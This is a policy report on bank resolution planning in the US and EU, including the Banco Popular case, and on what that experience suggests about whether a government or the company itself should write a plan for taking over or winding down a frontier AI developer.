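# Who Should Write the Takeover Plan for an AI Developer: Firm-Written Living Wills and Authority-Written Resolution Plans

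## What a resolution plan is and who can write it

A resolution plan sets out, before a firm is in trouble, how that firm would go through resolution. Resolution is the managed failure of a firm, in which its vital functions continue while its owners and creditors bear the losses. Governments began to require these plans for large banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In some countries the bank writes its own plan, commonly called a living will. In others the plan is written by a resolution authority, the public body with the legal power to take control of a failing bank and resolve it.

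The same choice of author arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A government that might one day have to restrict, run or wind down such a company's operations would want a plan for doing so, called a takeover plan in this report. Either the company or the government could write it. Bank regulators have worked with both kinds of plan for more than a decade, and their experience can inform the choice.

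### Why banks do not go through ordinary bankruptcy

Ordinary bankruptcy gives a company time. In the United States, the company files a petition with a court, and the filing stops its creditors from collecting what it owes them. A trustee may then sell the assets and pay the creditors in order of rank, or the company may stay in business and negotiate a repayment plan that the creditors vote on and the court confirms. Either process can take years.

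A manufacturer may survive that, but a bank generally cannot, because it owes its depositors money on demand and has lent much of that money out for years at a time. Merler (2018), in *Varieties of Banking Union*, attributes the difficulty to this mismatch between slow-to-sell assets and debts due at once. A court order that freezes creditors' claims on a bank also stops households from withdrawing their wages and employers from paying their staff.

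*Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), a legal study of the American rules, recounts that in the half century or so before 1933, unwinding a failed bank took about six years, and depositors got back only a fraction of their money at the end. Depositors knew this, so they rushed to withdraw at any hint of trouble. A failed bank also stopped operating at once, and local businesses lost a lender that knew their reputation and their market. About nine thousand banks failed in the four years before Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits.

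The FDIC's procedure is much faster. The bank's regulator closes it, usually on a Friday evening, and appoints the FDIC as receiver; neither the bank nor its creditors can make that decision. The FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. In about seven of every ten failures since 1933, it has found another bank to buy the assets and take on the deposits, and customers can use their bank again on Monday morning. If a large or complicated bank needs longer to find a buyer, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that keeps the failed bank's services going. If no acceptable bid arrives, the FDIC pays the insured depositors and sells the assets, and those with deposits above the insured limit wait for a share of the proceeds.

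Before 2008 this procedure covered banks with insured deposits, but not the large financial groups that owned them or operated alongside them. The two options Merler identifies for those groups were both costly. They could be bailed out, as the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG were, or go through a disorderly bankruptcy, as Lehman Brothers did.

The international standard for resolution is the Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its standard calls for resolution to begin when a firm is no longer viable, or is likely to become so, and has no reasonable prospect of recovering, preferably before its debts exceed its assets. The resolution authority should then be able to dismiss directors and senior managers, appoint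 an administrator, override the shareholders, move assets and deposits to a buyer or a bridge bank without the creditors' consent, and write down debt. Whoever writes a bank's resolution plan is therefore describing how officials would use these powers on its current owners and managers.

### Recovery plans and resolution plans

A recovery plan applies earlier, when the bank is under severe stress but still has a reasonable prospect of saving itself. The Financial Stability Board makes the firm's senior management responsible for writing, updating and carrying out this plan. Typical measures include raising new capital, suspending dividends and bonuses, selling subsidiaries and persuading lenders to swap debt for shares. The firm has to set in advance the criteria that trigger the plan, so that managers do not wait too long. Supervisors review the plan and should have the power to make the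 firm act on it.

A resolution plan applies when recovery has failed or was never feasible. It should identify the functions that must not stop, ways to preserve them or wind them down, the data officials will need, obstacles to resolution, steps to protect insured depositors, and how to exit the process. The Financial Stability Board makes the authorities responsible for developing, maintaining and executing the strategies in this plan.

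One plausible reason for the split is that a firm has more motive to write a good recovery plan than a good resolution plan. A successful recovery plan keeps the managers in their posts and lets the shareholders keep their shares, while a resolution plan can succeed fully even if the managers lose their posts and the shareholders lose their shares.

### The origin of living wills

Zhang notes that the phrase "living will" supposedly comes from a speech that Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, gave at a City of London banquet on June 17, 2009. But King (2009) recommended "making a will", which he called good housekeeping for banks as for everyone else. Members of the British Parliament were using "living will" by July. In medicine, the term already meant written instructions about treatment for a time when the patient can no longer decide. The comparison is a little misleading,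 because a patient writes a living will for their own benefit, whereas a bank's plan mainly benefits its depositors, the taxpayer and the rest of the financial system.

The British authorities had lacked proper resolution powers when the bank Northern Rock got into trouble, and Parliament had since supplied them. King argued that the authorities had also lacked facts about failing institutions, which had made it difficult to decide those institutions' future. King therefore wanted every regulated bank to produce a plan for its own orderly winding down. In the same paragraph, however, King asked the authorities of different countries to work together on detailed plans for each large cross-border institution. Banks and authorities were thus both candidates to write the plans from the start, the banks because they had the facts and the authorities because the largest banks operated in several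 countries.

In September 2009, leaders of the G20 group of large economies called in Pittsburgh for tools and frameworks for resolving financial groups. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) traces the Board's work on resolution to that call. The Key Attributes followed in October 2011, and the G20 endorsed them a month later.

The Financial Stability Board's standard favours having the authority write the resolution plan but does not require it. One provision makes senior management responsible for supplying input to "the preparation by the resolution authority of resolution plans". Another has the home country's authority lead the work on the plan for a global group. The text that most clearly assigns the writing to the authorities is in an annex, and the annexes are guidance rather than part of the standard itself. The Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes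 Assessment Methodology for the Banking Sector*, a handbook for judging whether a country complies, also provides for "cases where authorities require firms to prepare a resolution plan", so a country can apparently assign the writing to its banks and still meet the standard.

The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Bank Resolution Planning* (2019) found that sixteen of the Board's twenty-four member jurisdictions had a planning process, and that these processes varied considerably. American law requires large banks to submit their own plans, and the FDIC prepares separate ones, while the European Union's directive makes resolution authorities responsible for writing the plans.

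### Author, approver and executor

A resolution plan needs an author to draft it, an approver to accept or reject it, and an executor to carry it out. One body can do all three jobs. A resolution authority, for example, may write a plan, adopt it and eventually use it. The jobs can also be split among three different parties. The Financial Stability Board asks countries to clearly assign responsibility for developing, reviewing and approving plans.

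To see why the distinction matters, suppose a bank's resolution plan is to move its payments business into a bridge bank over a weekend. The payments software belongs to a sister company, which has the right to cancel the contract if the bank fails. The plan's author leaves this clause out, either because they have never seen it or because they would rather not reopen the contract. When the sister company cancels on Saturday, payments stop.

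Suppose instead that the author mentioned the clause but left it for management to resolve later. An approver who checks only that every required chapter is present will pass the plan, and payments will still stop on Saturday. Even if the approver sent the plan back and the bank rewrote the contract, the officials who arrive on Friday night may never have opened the plan. They may find that they have no power to keep the bank's engineers at work, or they may see markets falling and decide to do something else.

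The Financial Stability Board's rule for the defect in this example is that contracts for key services should survive resolution and be transferable to a bridge bank. The Board also wants firms to show that they can produce the essential information quickly, for example within 24 hours. But it treats the plan as guidance, so authorities have no duty to follow it and may adopt a different strategy when a crisis comes. That freedom is sensible because no author can foresee the crisis, though it also means that a good plan may have little effect on what happens.

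The executor needs a plan whose steps can be carried out with the people, powers, information and time available in the emergency. Reading a draft is a weak test of that. The Financial Stability Board reported in January 2026 that its members were putting more weight on crisis capabilities and testing, about fourteen years after the standard first called for plans.

### Ignorance and self-interest

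An authority does not run the bank, so it may not know which system depends on which contract or employee. The firm has an information advantage because it knows these things, but out of self-interest it may prefer a plan that protects its managers and owners, that avoids expensive changes to the business, or that nobody could carry out.

To address the authority's limited knowledge of the firm, the Financial Stability Board recommends that the authority have unimpeded access to the firm and that the firm keep a detailed inventory of its key information systems. It also recommends that firms supply data and analysis, including analysis of strategies and scenarios. This makes the distinction between firm-written and authority-written plans less clear, because if the authority bases its plan on the bank's own account of how it might fail, the authority can repeat the bank's omissions.

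Other measures are needed to deal with self-interest. The Financial Stability Board would let authorities change the assumptions and stress scenarios behind a firm's plan, and order changes to the firm's structure or business practices where these impede resolution. Authorities may also keep all or part of a resolution plan from the firm. This makes it harder for managers to prepare a defense, but it also hides the plan from the people best able to spot a mistake in it.

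Some scholars expected firm authorship to help, because a bank that had to describe its own failure would notice how complicated it had become and simplify. Zhang reviews this literature and doubts the claim, partly because improving the governance of large financial institutions is very hard, and partly because drafting probably costs little to a bank that files plans repeatedly. Even if drafting had the side effect of making a bank simplify its subsidiaries, the bank might still produce a plan that officials could not use.

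### Three meanings of taking over an AI developer

"Takeover" of an AI developer could mean at least three things, and they call for different plans.

A government might order the company to withhold a model from release, withdraw it from customers, limit who may use it, or halt its training. The company would keep its managers, and its own engineers would carry out the order. Whoever writes a plan for this would need to know where copies of the model are running, who can switch them off, and which customers a shutdown would harm.

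A government might also run the company's systems under public control. Officials, or an administrator they appoint, would decide who has access to the computers and to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). The nearest equivalent in banking is the authority's power to install an administrator or move operations to a bridge bank. Public control would depend heavily on whether the staff stayed.

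The company might instead run out of money, and somebody would have to wind it down. The questions would then be close to those of bank resolution: which services must continue and for how long, who may buy the weights, and what the creditors receive. A bank-style trigger would also fit, because the company would no longer be viable.

A government could restrict a developer's model, or take control of the systems that run it, while the developer was solvent and successful, perhaps because its models had become so capable. Managers who wrote the plan for either event would be planning how they would lose control of a successful company.

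## United States: large banks write their own plans

In 2010, Congress required large American banks to write their own resolution plans under section 165(d) of the Dodd–Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The FDIC, which resolves failed banks, had asked for this. According to Zhang, Sheila Bair, then its chair, recommended in January 2010 that large interconnected firms develop their own liquidation plans, and the FDIC proposed a version for large banks before the Act passed.

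The Act also gave the FDIC a new power to take control of a whole financial group, and the FDIC writes its own strategy for doing so. A group can therefore have both a plan it wrote for bankruptcy and a plan the FDIC wrote for a takeover.

### Which companies file

The Act first covered bank holding companies (the parent companies of banking groups) with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, though the Federal Reserve can still extend the requirement to companies with at least $100 billion. The joint rule of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, *Resolution Plans* (eCFR, 2019), also covers foreign banks with American operations and at least $250 billion in assets worldwide, and any nonbank financial company that the Federal Reserve supervises.

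In *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 79 companies that filed plans in the most recent round. Eight are the American banks whose failure could most disrupt the financial system, and they file every two years. Another 16 file every three years. Both groups alternate between a full plan and a narrower one focused on capital and cash, so even the largest American banks file a full plan only every four years. The remaining 55 file a short update every three years. Under the original rule, everyone filed annually.

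A company's duty to file a plan can end and later return. According to American Express' *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025), the 2019 rule ended the company's filing requirement, but the company moved into a higher regulatory category in August 2024, and its next plan was due in October 2025.

### What the plan must contain

The Act requires the plan to cover only a few things. According to its text, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Supervision and Prudential Standards for Nonbank Financial Companies*, the company must explain how it protects its insured bank from the risks of its other businesses. It must also fully describe its ownership, assets, debts and contracts, and identify its major trading partners, the guarantees that tie its parts together and the parties that hold its collateral. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly require more, and have added many requirements.

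*Test Your Resolution*, by the lawyers Mayer and Tarbert (2011), describes the strategic analysis as the central part of the plan under the first joint rule. In it, the company states its assumptions, the actions it would take for itself and its important subsidiaries, and the money each of them would need. The company may not assume extraordinary support from any government, and it must plan for economic conditions that the Federal Reserve supplies, from ordinary to severely adverse. Mayer and Tarbert compare the exercise to a law school exam, because the bank must respond to failure scenarios that may have little to do with how it would actually fail.

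The plan must also deal with the company's critical operations, which the joint rule defines as those whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States. The larger filers need a process for identifying these operations themselves. A bank has some reason to keep the list short, since each item needs a plan. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can add operations the bank left out, but the rule requires them to check for omissions only once every six years.

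### A plan for bankruptcy, not for a takeover

The joint rule defines a "rapid and orderly resolution" as a reorganization or liquidation under the Bankruptcy Code that the company can complete within a reasonable time and in a way that substantially reduces the danger to financial stability. This is hard to achieve because ordinary bankruptcy is badly suited to banks.

The eight largest American banks all plan to use a strategy called single point of entry, in which only the parent company goes bankrupt. Suppose a parent company owns a bank, a securities dealer and a payments business, and has issued $100 billion of long-term bonds. The dealer loses $40 billion. The parent uses its own resources to rebuild the dealer's capital, then files for bankruptcy alone. With the court's approval, the shares in all three subsidiaries pass to a new company, and the subsidiaries open as usual on Monday.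 The parent's shareholders and bondholders bear the loss.

Most of the 16 companies that file full plans every three years use a different strategy, multiple point of entry. The parent typically files for bankruptcy, the FDIC resolves the insured bank, and the other subsidiaries go through whatever procedures apply to them.

A single-point-of-entry plan depends heavily on the managers of the failing company. They have to calculate how much money the subsidiaries will need, send it in time, and persuade the board to file for bankruptcy while enough remains. If they wait, hoping for a recovery, the money may run out. Regulators therefore want banks to set numerical triggers that force the board or senior managers to decide. Bloomfield and Wellman report in *FRB and FDIC Cast a Critical Eye on Resolution Plans* that the agencies reviewed the 2018 plans of four foreign banks, that none of the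 four had linked its triggers to capital, and that one relied entirely on its managers' discretion. Some commenters asked the agencies to endorse single point of entry as a credible strategy, but the agencies declined and noted that it remained untested.

Under this plan, the company starts the process, a judge supervises it, and the FDIC steps in only if the insured bank also fails. No government official takes control of the group, so a section 165(d) plan is a poor model for planning a government takeover of an AI developer, even though it is the best-known example of a firm-written living will.

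Under the Act, the plan does not bind the bankruptcy court, a receiver or any other authority that resolves the company, and nobody can sue based on it. Mayer and Tarbert add that it does not bind the company that wrote it either.

### Review and sanctions

Staff at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan and sort its weaknesses by severity. A deficiency is a weakness that the two agencies jointly believe could undermine the plan's feasibility. A shortcoming is less serious but still raises questions about feasibility. GAO examined the staff papers on 27 plans from ten companies and found that reviewers considered the nature of each weakness, its potential effect and how likely that effect was. Officials told GAO that they relied largely on professional judgment.

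The two agencies' boards make the final decision. If one board sees a deficiency and the other sees a shortcoming, the finding counts as a shortcoming. If only one board sees a shortcoming, the letter to the company describes the problem but makes no formal finding. GAO found eight cases in which the agencies disagreed, seven about whether a weakness was a deficiency and one about whether it was a shortcoming, and the milder view prevailed in all of them.

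If the agencies jointly find that a plan is "not credible" or would not facilitate an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the company what the deficiencies are. The company usually has 90 days to submit a revised plan, which must include any changes to its business or structure that would make the plan work. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies may jointly impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the company's growth, activities or operations. Under the current rule in the eCFR, these restrictions end when both agencies accept a revised plan. If two years pass without an acceptable revision, the agencies may order the company to sell parts of its business, after consulting a council of federal financial regulators.

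A bank with an unworkable plan could therefore operate for more than two years before anyone could order it to sell anything. The agencies can reject the plan and penalize the bank, but section 165(d) does not let them write the plan themselves.

### Title II and the FDIC's own strategy

Title II of the Dodd–Frank Act covers cases where bankruptcy would do too much damage. For a banking group, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend using it. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then determine, among other things, that the company is in default or in danger of default, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private alternative is available. If the Secretary does, the FDIC becomes receiver and takes control of the company.

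The FDIC published its expected approach in April 2024. According to GAO, the FDIC would take over the parent company and transfer the subsidiaries, the assets and some of the debts to a bridge company, which works like a bridge bank. The FDIC would rebuild the subsidiaries' capital from the group's own resources, make sure the group had enough cash, replace the most senior leaders and keep essential staff. The FDIC and the new managers would then decide which parts to restructure, sell or close.

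This closely resembles the strategy in the largest banks' own plans. Zhang notes that the FDIC chose single point of entry for Title II and that the largest banks adopted it for their bankruptcy plans, perhaps under pressure from regulators. The central idea in the bank-written plans therefore came from the FDIC.

The FDIC expects to use models and data from the section 165(d) process to estimate how much funding a Title II resolution would need. Its analysis would also start with the options for selling or winding down businesses listed in the bank's plan. If a bank's model underestimates how much cash its trading arm would need, the FDIC may repeat the mistake and would discover it after taking control.

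Having the authority write the plan also has a weakness, because nobody rejects the FDIC's draft. In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the agency had not consistently focused on preparing to use Title II and made 17 recommendations. By March 2025 the FDIC had fully addressed seven. The unfinished work included better procedures for carrying out a resolution, and plans for individual nonbank companies and for the market utilities that process payments and trades. FDIC officials told GAO that staff cuts might delay the rest. A bank that missed its deadlines like this could face sanctions. The FDIC has never used Title II, and Zhang argues that regulators are afraid to try an untested tool during a panic.

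### The cost of writing and the early rejections

The FDIC collected 914 plans from 163 institutions between July 2012 and December 2023, according to Zhang. These include plans that insured banks file under a separate FDIC rule, such as Silicon Valley Bank's. Filings peaked at 175 a year in 2014 and 2015, and fell to four in 2020, after the agencies lengthened the filing cycle.

Companies reported spending between 55,000 and about 1 million staff hours a year on their early plans, according to a GAO study of the first three years that Zhang cites. At 2,000 working hours per person, that is roughly 28 to 500 full-time employees at a single company. Annual costs ranged from $500,000 to $105 million, and some companies paid outside lawyers and consultants as much as $25 million. The FDIC spent a little over $3 million a year assessing the plans. The Federal Reserve had 144 staff assessing all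 the plans in 2015, so one large bank could have several times as many people writing its own.

In August 2014 the agencies criticized the 2013 plans of the eleven largest and most complex filers. They said the plans made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave, and that the banks had failed to make structural changes that would ease a resolution. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so no statutory deadline began to run, but both agencies told the banks to improve their plans by July 2015.

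In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found the 2015 plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo not credible, and gave the banks until October to fix them. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Neither of those two rejections had legal effect, because the other agency disagreed.

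Four of the five banks satisfied the agencies on time. Wells Fargo fixed one of its three deficiencies but not the other two, which concerned its legal structure and the services shared among its subsidiaries. In December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities and from acquiring nonbank subsidiaries. These restrictions were probably a mild penalty for a mostly domestic lender, but the bank submitted an acceptable revision within months, and the agencies lifted them in April 2017. GAO found that banks missed the deadline for only two deficiencies in the plans from 2015 onwards, which matches this case. The agencies have never ordered a bank to sell assets under section 165(d).

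### Does writing the plan improve the bank?

Some hoped that drafting a plan would lead a bank to simplify itself, an idea Zhang traces to David Skeel's writing in 2011. That same year, Adam Feibelman thought living wills could become one of the major innovations of the post-crisis reforms. A related argument is that having to draft a plan discourages complexity, because a bank with 2,000 subsidiaries has more to describe than one with 200.

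Writing its own plan could plausibly lead a bank to fix a forgotten contract clause. Managers who find a clause that would cut off a vital service can often renegotiate it at little cost. They seem less likely to simplify a complicated structure that earns money or saves tax, because they already know about it and want to keep it.

Nizan Packin argued against living wills in 2012, and Adriana Robertson questioned the credibility of the requirement in 2018. Credibility affects both how useful a plan is and how well the bank writes it. If a bank's managers expect a government rescue in a crisis, or doubt that regulators would ever break up the bank, they have little reason to do more than pass the review. Zhang shares this doubt. The supposed tax on complexity is small for a bank that earns billions, even at $105 million a year.

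Some of the evidence favors the optimists. GAO counted five weaknesses related to legal structure in the largest American banks' 2015 plans, three in the next round and none in the two rounds after that. Bloomfield and Wellman report that four foreign banks (Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS) shrank their American operations between their 2015 and 2018 plans.

But banks made these changes after regulators had criticized earlier plans and told them what they expected, so the changes are better evidence that a strict approver can get results than that banks learn from drafting. Other rules were also changing at the same time. For example, the agencies found no weaknesses concerning capital after 2015, and Federal Reserve officials partly credited a separate rule that makes the largest banks hold enough long-term debt to absorb losses.

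If writing their own plans made banks simpler, that would be a reason to let firms write them. But an authority that wrote the plan could order the same simplification if it had the power to change a firm's structure. A better argument for letting firms write the plans may be that the work creates a group of employees who know where the contracts, systems and cash are, though the benefit lasts only as long as those employees stay.

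### Why the count of weaknesses fell

GAO counted the weaknesses that the agencies identified in their letters on plans from 2013 to 2023. The table adds together GAO's figures for American and foreign filers.

| Plan year | Shortcomings | Deficiencies |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2013/2014 | 104 | 0 |
| 2015 | 28 | 18 |
| 2017/2018 | 10 | 0 |
| 2019/2020 | 6 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |

The zero in the top row is misleading because the agencies did not formally label weaknesses in their letters on the 2013 and 2014 plans. GAO therefore classified them all as shortcomings, including the problems that had led the FDIC to call the plans not credible. The 18 deficiencies in the next row were in the five plans that the agencies jointly rejected in 2016. The two deficiencies from 2021 were in one foreign bank's plan. The 2023 row covers only the eight largest American banks.

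About 86 percent of the weaknesses were in plans from 2013 to 2015. Agency officials told GAO that the plans had matured as banks and regulators learned more, and that reviews had shifted from fundamental problems to whether banks could carry out their strategies. Much of the early improvement was probably real, because the first plans had obvious faults, the regulators described them, and the banks risked sanctions if they did nothing.

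The banks had also learned what reviewers wanted to read, and a bank can make a capability sound better than it is. When the agencies tested the 2023 plans, they asked banks to show how they would unwind their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on prices, interest rates or other measures) under assumptions different from the banks' own. In June 2024 they announced weaknesses at four of the eight largest banks, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, which had all been filing plans for over a decade. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, so it was recorded as a shortcoming.

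The count also leaves out some problems that the agencies knew about. They noticed that some of the 2021 plans from the group of 16 relied on optimistic assumptions about the resources available in bankruptcy or about access to financial assistance. They responded partly by issuing new guidance in August 2024, and the table shows only two shortcomings and two deficiencies for that year. More recently, the agencies expressed doubts about the feasibility of the plan American Express submitted on its return to the system. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that they issued no formal deficiency for it or for any of the 14 other plans in that group.

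In May 2026 the agencies announced that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the July 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) adds that Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had fixed their derivatives weaknesses.

But the review had changed by then. The law firm Moore & Van Allen, in *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, notes that at least some of the eight banks had received a shortcoming in every earlier cycle. It attributes the restrained tone of the 2026 letters to the second Trump administration's deregulatory policy and to staff shortages at the agencies. When the agencies accepted the derivatives fixes, they cited confirmation from the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors, who may be careful and independent of the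 drafting team but still work for the bank that wrote the plan.

Moore & Van Allen do not think the regulators have given up. The 2025 plans described exercises in which banks practiced selling assets faster, delaying payments and drawing on backup funding. The agencies intend to run more tests of their own when the next full plans arrive in 2027. Even so, the clean 2026 result is weak evidence that the plans improved, because reviewers also relied more on the banks that year. Softer review cannot easily explain the much larger fall before 2018, when the agencies had recently rejected five plans and sanctioned Wells Fargo.

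None of the eight banks has gone through the bankruptcy its plan describes, so no version of the count shows whether a plan would work. Jonathan Gould, who heads the federal agency that supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, thinks a real failure would almost certainly depart from the plan. Gould (2026) abstained from the vote on the May letters and called the process "extralegal" because the agencies had created binding requirements through letters and guidance. Gould says the agencies first wanted plans, then the capability to carry them out, and then assurance that the capability existed, and regards this as a growing burden with little value. But if written plans are as unreliable as Gould believes, tests of what a bank can do seem more useful than the plans.

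### The rules in late 2026

Section 165(d) and the 2019 joint rule remain in force. Gould wants longer intervals between filings, and he also wants a review of the accumulated guidance. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, Hill says the FDIC expects to reconsider parts of the process with the Federal Reserve and wants to remove requirements whose benefits do not justify their burdens.

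The FDIC has already proposed a larger change to its separate rule for insured banks. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), banks would supply the operational information that the FDIC needs in a failure, with much less emphasis on strategy. The proposal does not change section 165(d), but if regulators took the same approach there, large banks would provide the facts and the authority would have to decide how to use them.

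## European Union and United Kingdom: the authority writes the plan

The FDIC's proposal for insured banks would move part of the American system closer to the European one, which two EU laws from 2014 set up. The Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive applies throughout the European Union. The Single Resolution Mechanism Regulation applies in the banking union, which consists mainly of member states that use the euro. These states share a bank supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), and a resolution authority, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that has had its full powers since January 2016.

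### Who does what

The bank still writes its own recovery plan. Under Article 9 of the Directive, the plan must include indicators that show when the bank should consider acting. The bank chooses the indicators, and its supervisor must agree to them. The bank may act before it reaches an indicator, or do nothing after it reaches one, but it must tell its supervisor of either decision without delay. The Board also examines the recovery plan for measures that would make resolution harder. For instance, a bank that planned to raise cash by selling its best subsidiary might leave too little for a later buyer.

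Article 10 of the Directive requires the resolution authority to write the resolution plan. The table shows how the Directive and the Regulation (also on EUR-Lex) divide the work for a large bank in the banking union.

| Task | Who does it | Where the law assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | Bank | Directive, Articles 5–9 |
| Information and help with drafting | Bank | Directive, Article 11; Regulation, Article 8 |
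| Resolution plan | Board | Regulation, Articles 7 and 8 |
| Assessing resolvability and removing obstacles | Board | Regulation, Article 10 |
| Loss-absorbing requirement | Board | Regulation, Article 12 |
| Finding that the bank is failing | ECB, or the Board if the ECB does not act | Regulation, Article 18 |
| Resolution decision | Board, with the European Commission's endorsement | Regulation, Article 18 |
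| Carrying out the decision | National resolution authority | Regulation, Article 18 |

The Board plans for banks that the ECB supervises directly and for other cross-border groups. National authorities plan for the rest under Article 9 of the Regulation. The Single Resolution Board's *The Single Resolution Mechanism* (2016) explains that an internal resolution team drafts each of the Board's plans. The team includes staff from the Board and from the national authorities, so some of its members work for the bodies that would have to carry out the plan.

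The Board both writes and approves the plan. It has to consult the ECB, but for a bank that operates only within the banking union, no outside body can reject the plan. The FDIC's own strategy for Title II has the same weakness.

The plan must estimate how long each step would take, show how the bank's critical functions could be separated from its other functions, and describe the systems that have to keep running. It must cover the bank failing on its own and failing during a wider crisis. It must not assume a government bailout or emergency loans from a central bank.

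The plan may count on limited support from the Single Resolution Fund, which the banking industry pays for. Restoy and Walters (2026), in *What needs to be done to improve the efficiency of the resolution*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, explain that the bank's owners and creditors must first absorb losses equal to at least 8 percent of its liabilities and own funds. The Fund can then contribute up to 5 percent of the same total. If that total is €100 billion, owners and creditors must absorb at least €8 billion in losses before the Fund can contribute up to €5 billion.

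The bank must cooperate as much as the authority needs and provide all the information required for the plan. The law entitles the bank to see only a summary of the plan's key elements, but the plan must record any opinion the bank gives on it.

### The power to change the bank

The Board assesses whether a bank is resolvable while drafting the bank's plan. Under Article 10 of the Regulation, a bank is resolvable if the Board could feasibly and credibly either put it through ordinary insolvency or use resolution powers on it, while keeping its critical functions going and avoiding serious harm to the financial system as far as possible.

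If the Board finds a substantive obstacle, it sends the bank a report, and the bank has four months to propose a remedy. If the proposal is inadequate, the Board can instruct the national authority to order the bank to rewrite service contracts, sell assets, stop an activity or reorganize its subsidiaries. The Board must show why the bank's proposal would not work and why the order is proportionate. In principle, the Board could order a sale as soon as it rejected the bank's first proposal, without the two-year wait that American regulators face.

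The Board also decides how much capital and long-term debt the bank must have available to absorb losses. This matters because most of the Board's plans rely on bail-in, in which the authority cancels some of the bank's debt or converts it into shares. A bank funded almost entirely by insured deposits would have little debt to cancel or convert. For the seven largest and most internationally connected banks, the requirement in the 2025 planning cycle averaged nearly 24 percent of risk-weighted assets, according to the Single Resolution Board's *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026).

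When a bank has too little capital and debt to meet this requirement and its capital buffers together, the Board can limit its dividends and bonuses. If the shortfall lasts nine months, the Board generally must limit them.

One advantage of authority-written plans is that the same body can choose a strategy and require the bank to prepare for it. If the plan depends on converting debt, the Board can make the bank issue the debt. But the bank may then be well prepared for only one kind of failure.

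### From the plan to a decision

The Board can put a bank into resolution if the bank is failing or likely to fail, no private or supervisory measure would save it in time, and resolution is necessary in the public interest. The Board then adopts a resolution scheme, which sets out what will happen to the bank. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to it. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also ask the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to reject the scheme on public interest grounds or change how much the Fund contributes.

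Restoy and Walters trace these extra steps to court rulings, beginning in 1958, that restrict the discretion of EU agencies. Because of the steps, the Board cannot carry out its own plan without another institution's agreement, which it must get during a crisis.

Article 23 requires the Board, the Commission and the Council to follow the resolution plan unless the Board judges that other actions would work better. This rule is somewhat stronger than the one in the United States, where section 165(d) plans do not bind the authorities at all, although the Board both writes the plan and decides whether to depart from it.

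### Banco Popular, June 2017

The Single Resolution Board departed from its plan for Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group. It had adopted the plan on December 5, 2016 (Single Resolution Board, 2017). The plan concluded that ordinary insolvency was not a credible option because the bank was too large and too closely connected to others. It listed the bank's critical functions as taking deposits, lending to small and medium-sized businesses, and providing payment and cash services.

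The plan's preferred strategy was a bail-in at the parent bank, in which the authorities would use the bank's debt to rebuild its capital. The bank's management would then submit a plan to reorganize the business within a month.

The bank ran out of cash instead. In February 2017 it disclosed a loss of almost €3.5 billion for 2016. Rating agencies downgraded it, the bank announced that its chief executive would leave after less than a year, and customers withdrew their money. Insured deposits fell from €28.4 billion at the end of December to €21.2 billion at the end of March. On May 12 the bank's cash and easily sold assets fell below the minimum that regulators required.

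On June 2, the ECB warned the Board that Banco Popular might be unable to pay its debts within the following week. The Board started a sale the next day. Two potential buyers signed confidentiality agreements on June 4 and received access to the bank's records on June 5. By then the bank was receiving emergency loans from Spain's central bank, but the central bank could not lend it enough.

On June 6, the bank's directors and the ECB each concluded that the bank was likely to fail. One binding offer arrived on June 7. The Board adopted its resolution scheme that day, and the Commission endorsed it.

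The scheme cancelled all of Banco Popular's existing shares, which had a nominal value of about €2.1 billion. It converted roughly €1.35 billion of the bank's riskiest debt into new shares and cancelled those too. It also converted about €685 million of safer but still subordinated debt into new shares, which went to the buyer, Banco Santander. The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that the sale had used no public funds. Banco Popular continued to operate normally as part of Santander.

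### Why the Board left its plan

The Board explained that the 2016 plan had assumed the bank would fail because it lacked capital. A bail-in, which converts debt into shares, reduces what a bank owes but does not bring in the cash that departing depositors want. The bank had already pledged many of its assets as collateral, which made it harder to borrow more. The Board therefore could not be sure that a bail-in would solve the problem quickly enough. It rejected a bridge bank because a sale would achieve the same result sooner.

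The assumption already looked questionable when the Board adopted the plan. According to the ECB's later assessment, the bank's cash position had been deteriorating since October 2016, two months earlier. The Board may have been working from older data, and the withdrawals may have seemed decisive only in hindsight. Still, the plan was designed for the wrong kind of failure, even though it was only six months old when the bank failed.

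A takeover plan for an AI developer could go wrong in the same way. A plan written only for the company running out of money would be of limited use if the government had to take control because of a dangerous model.

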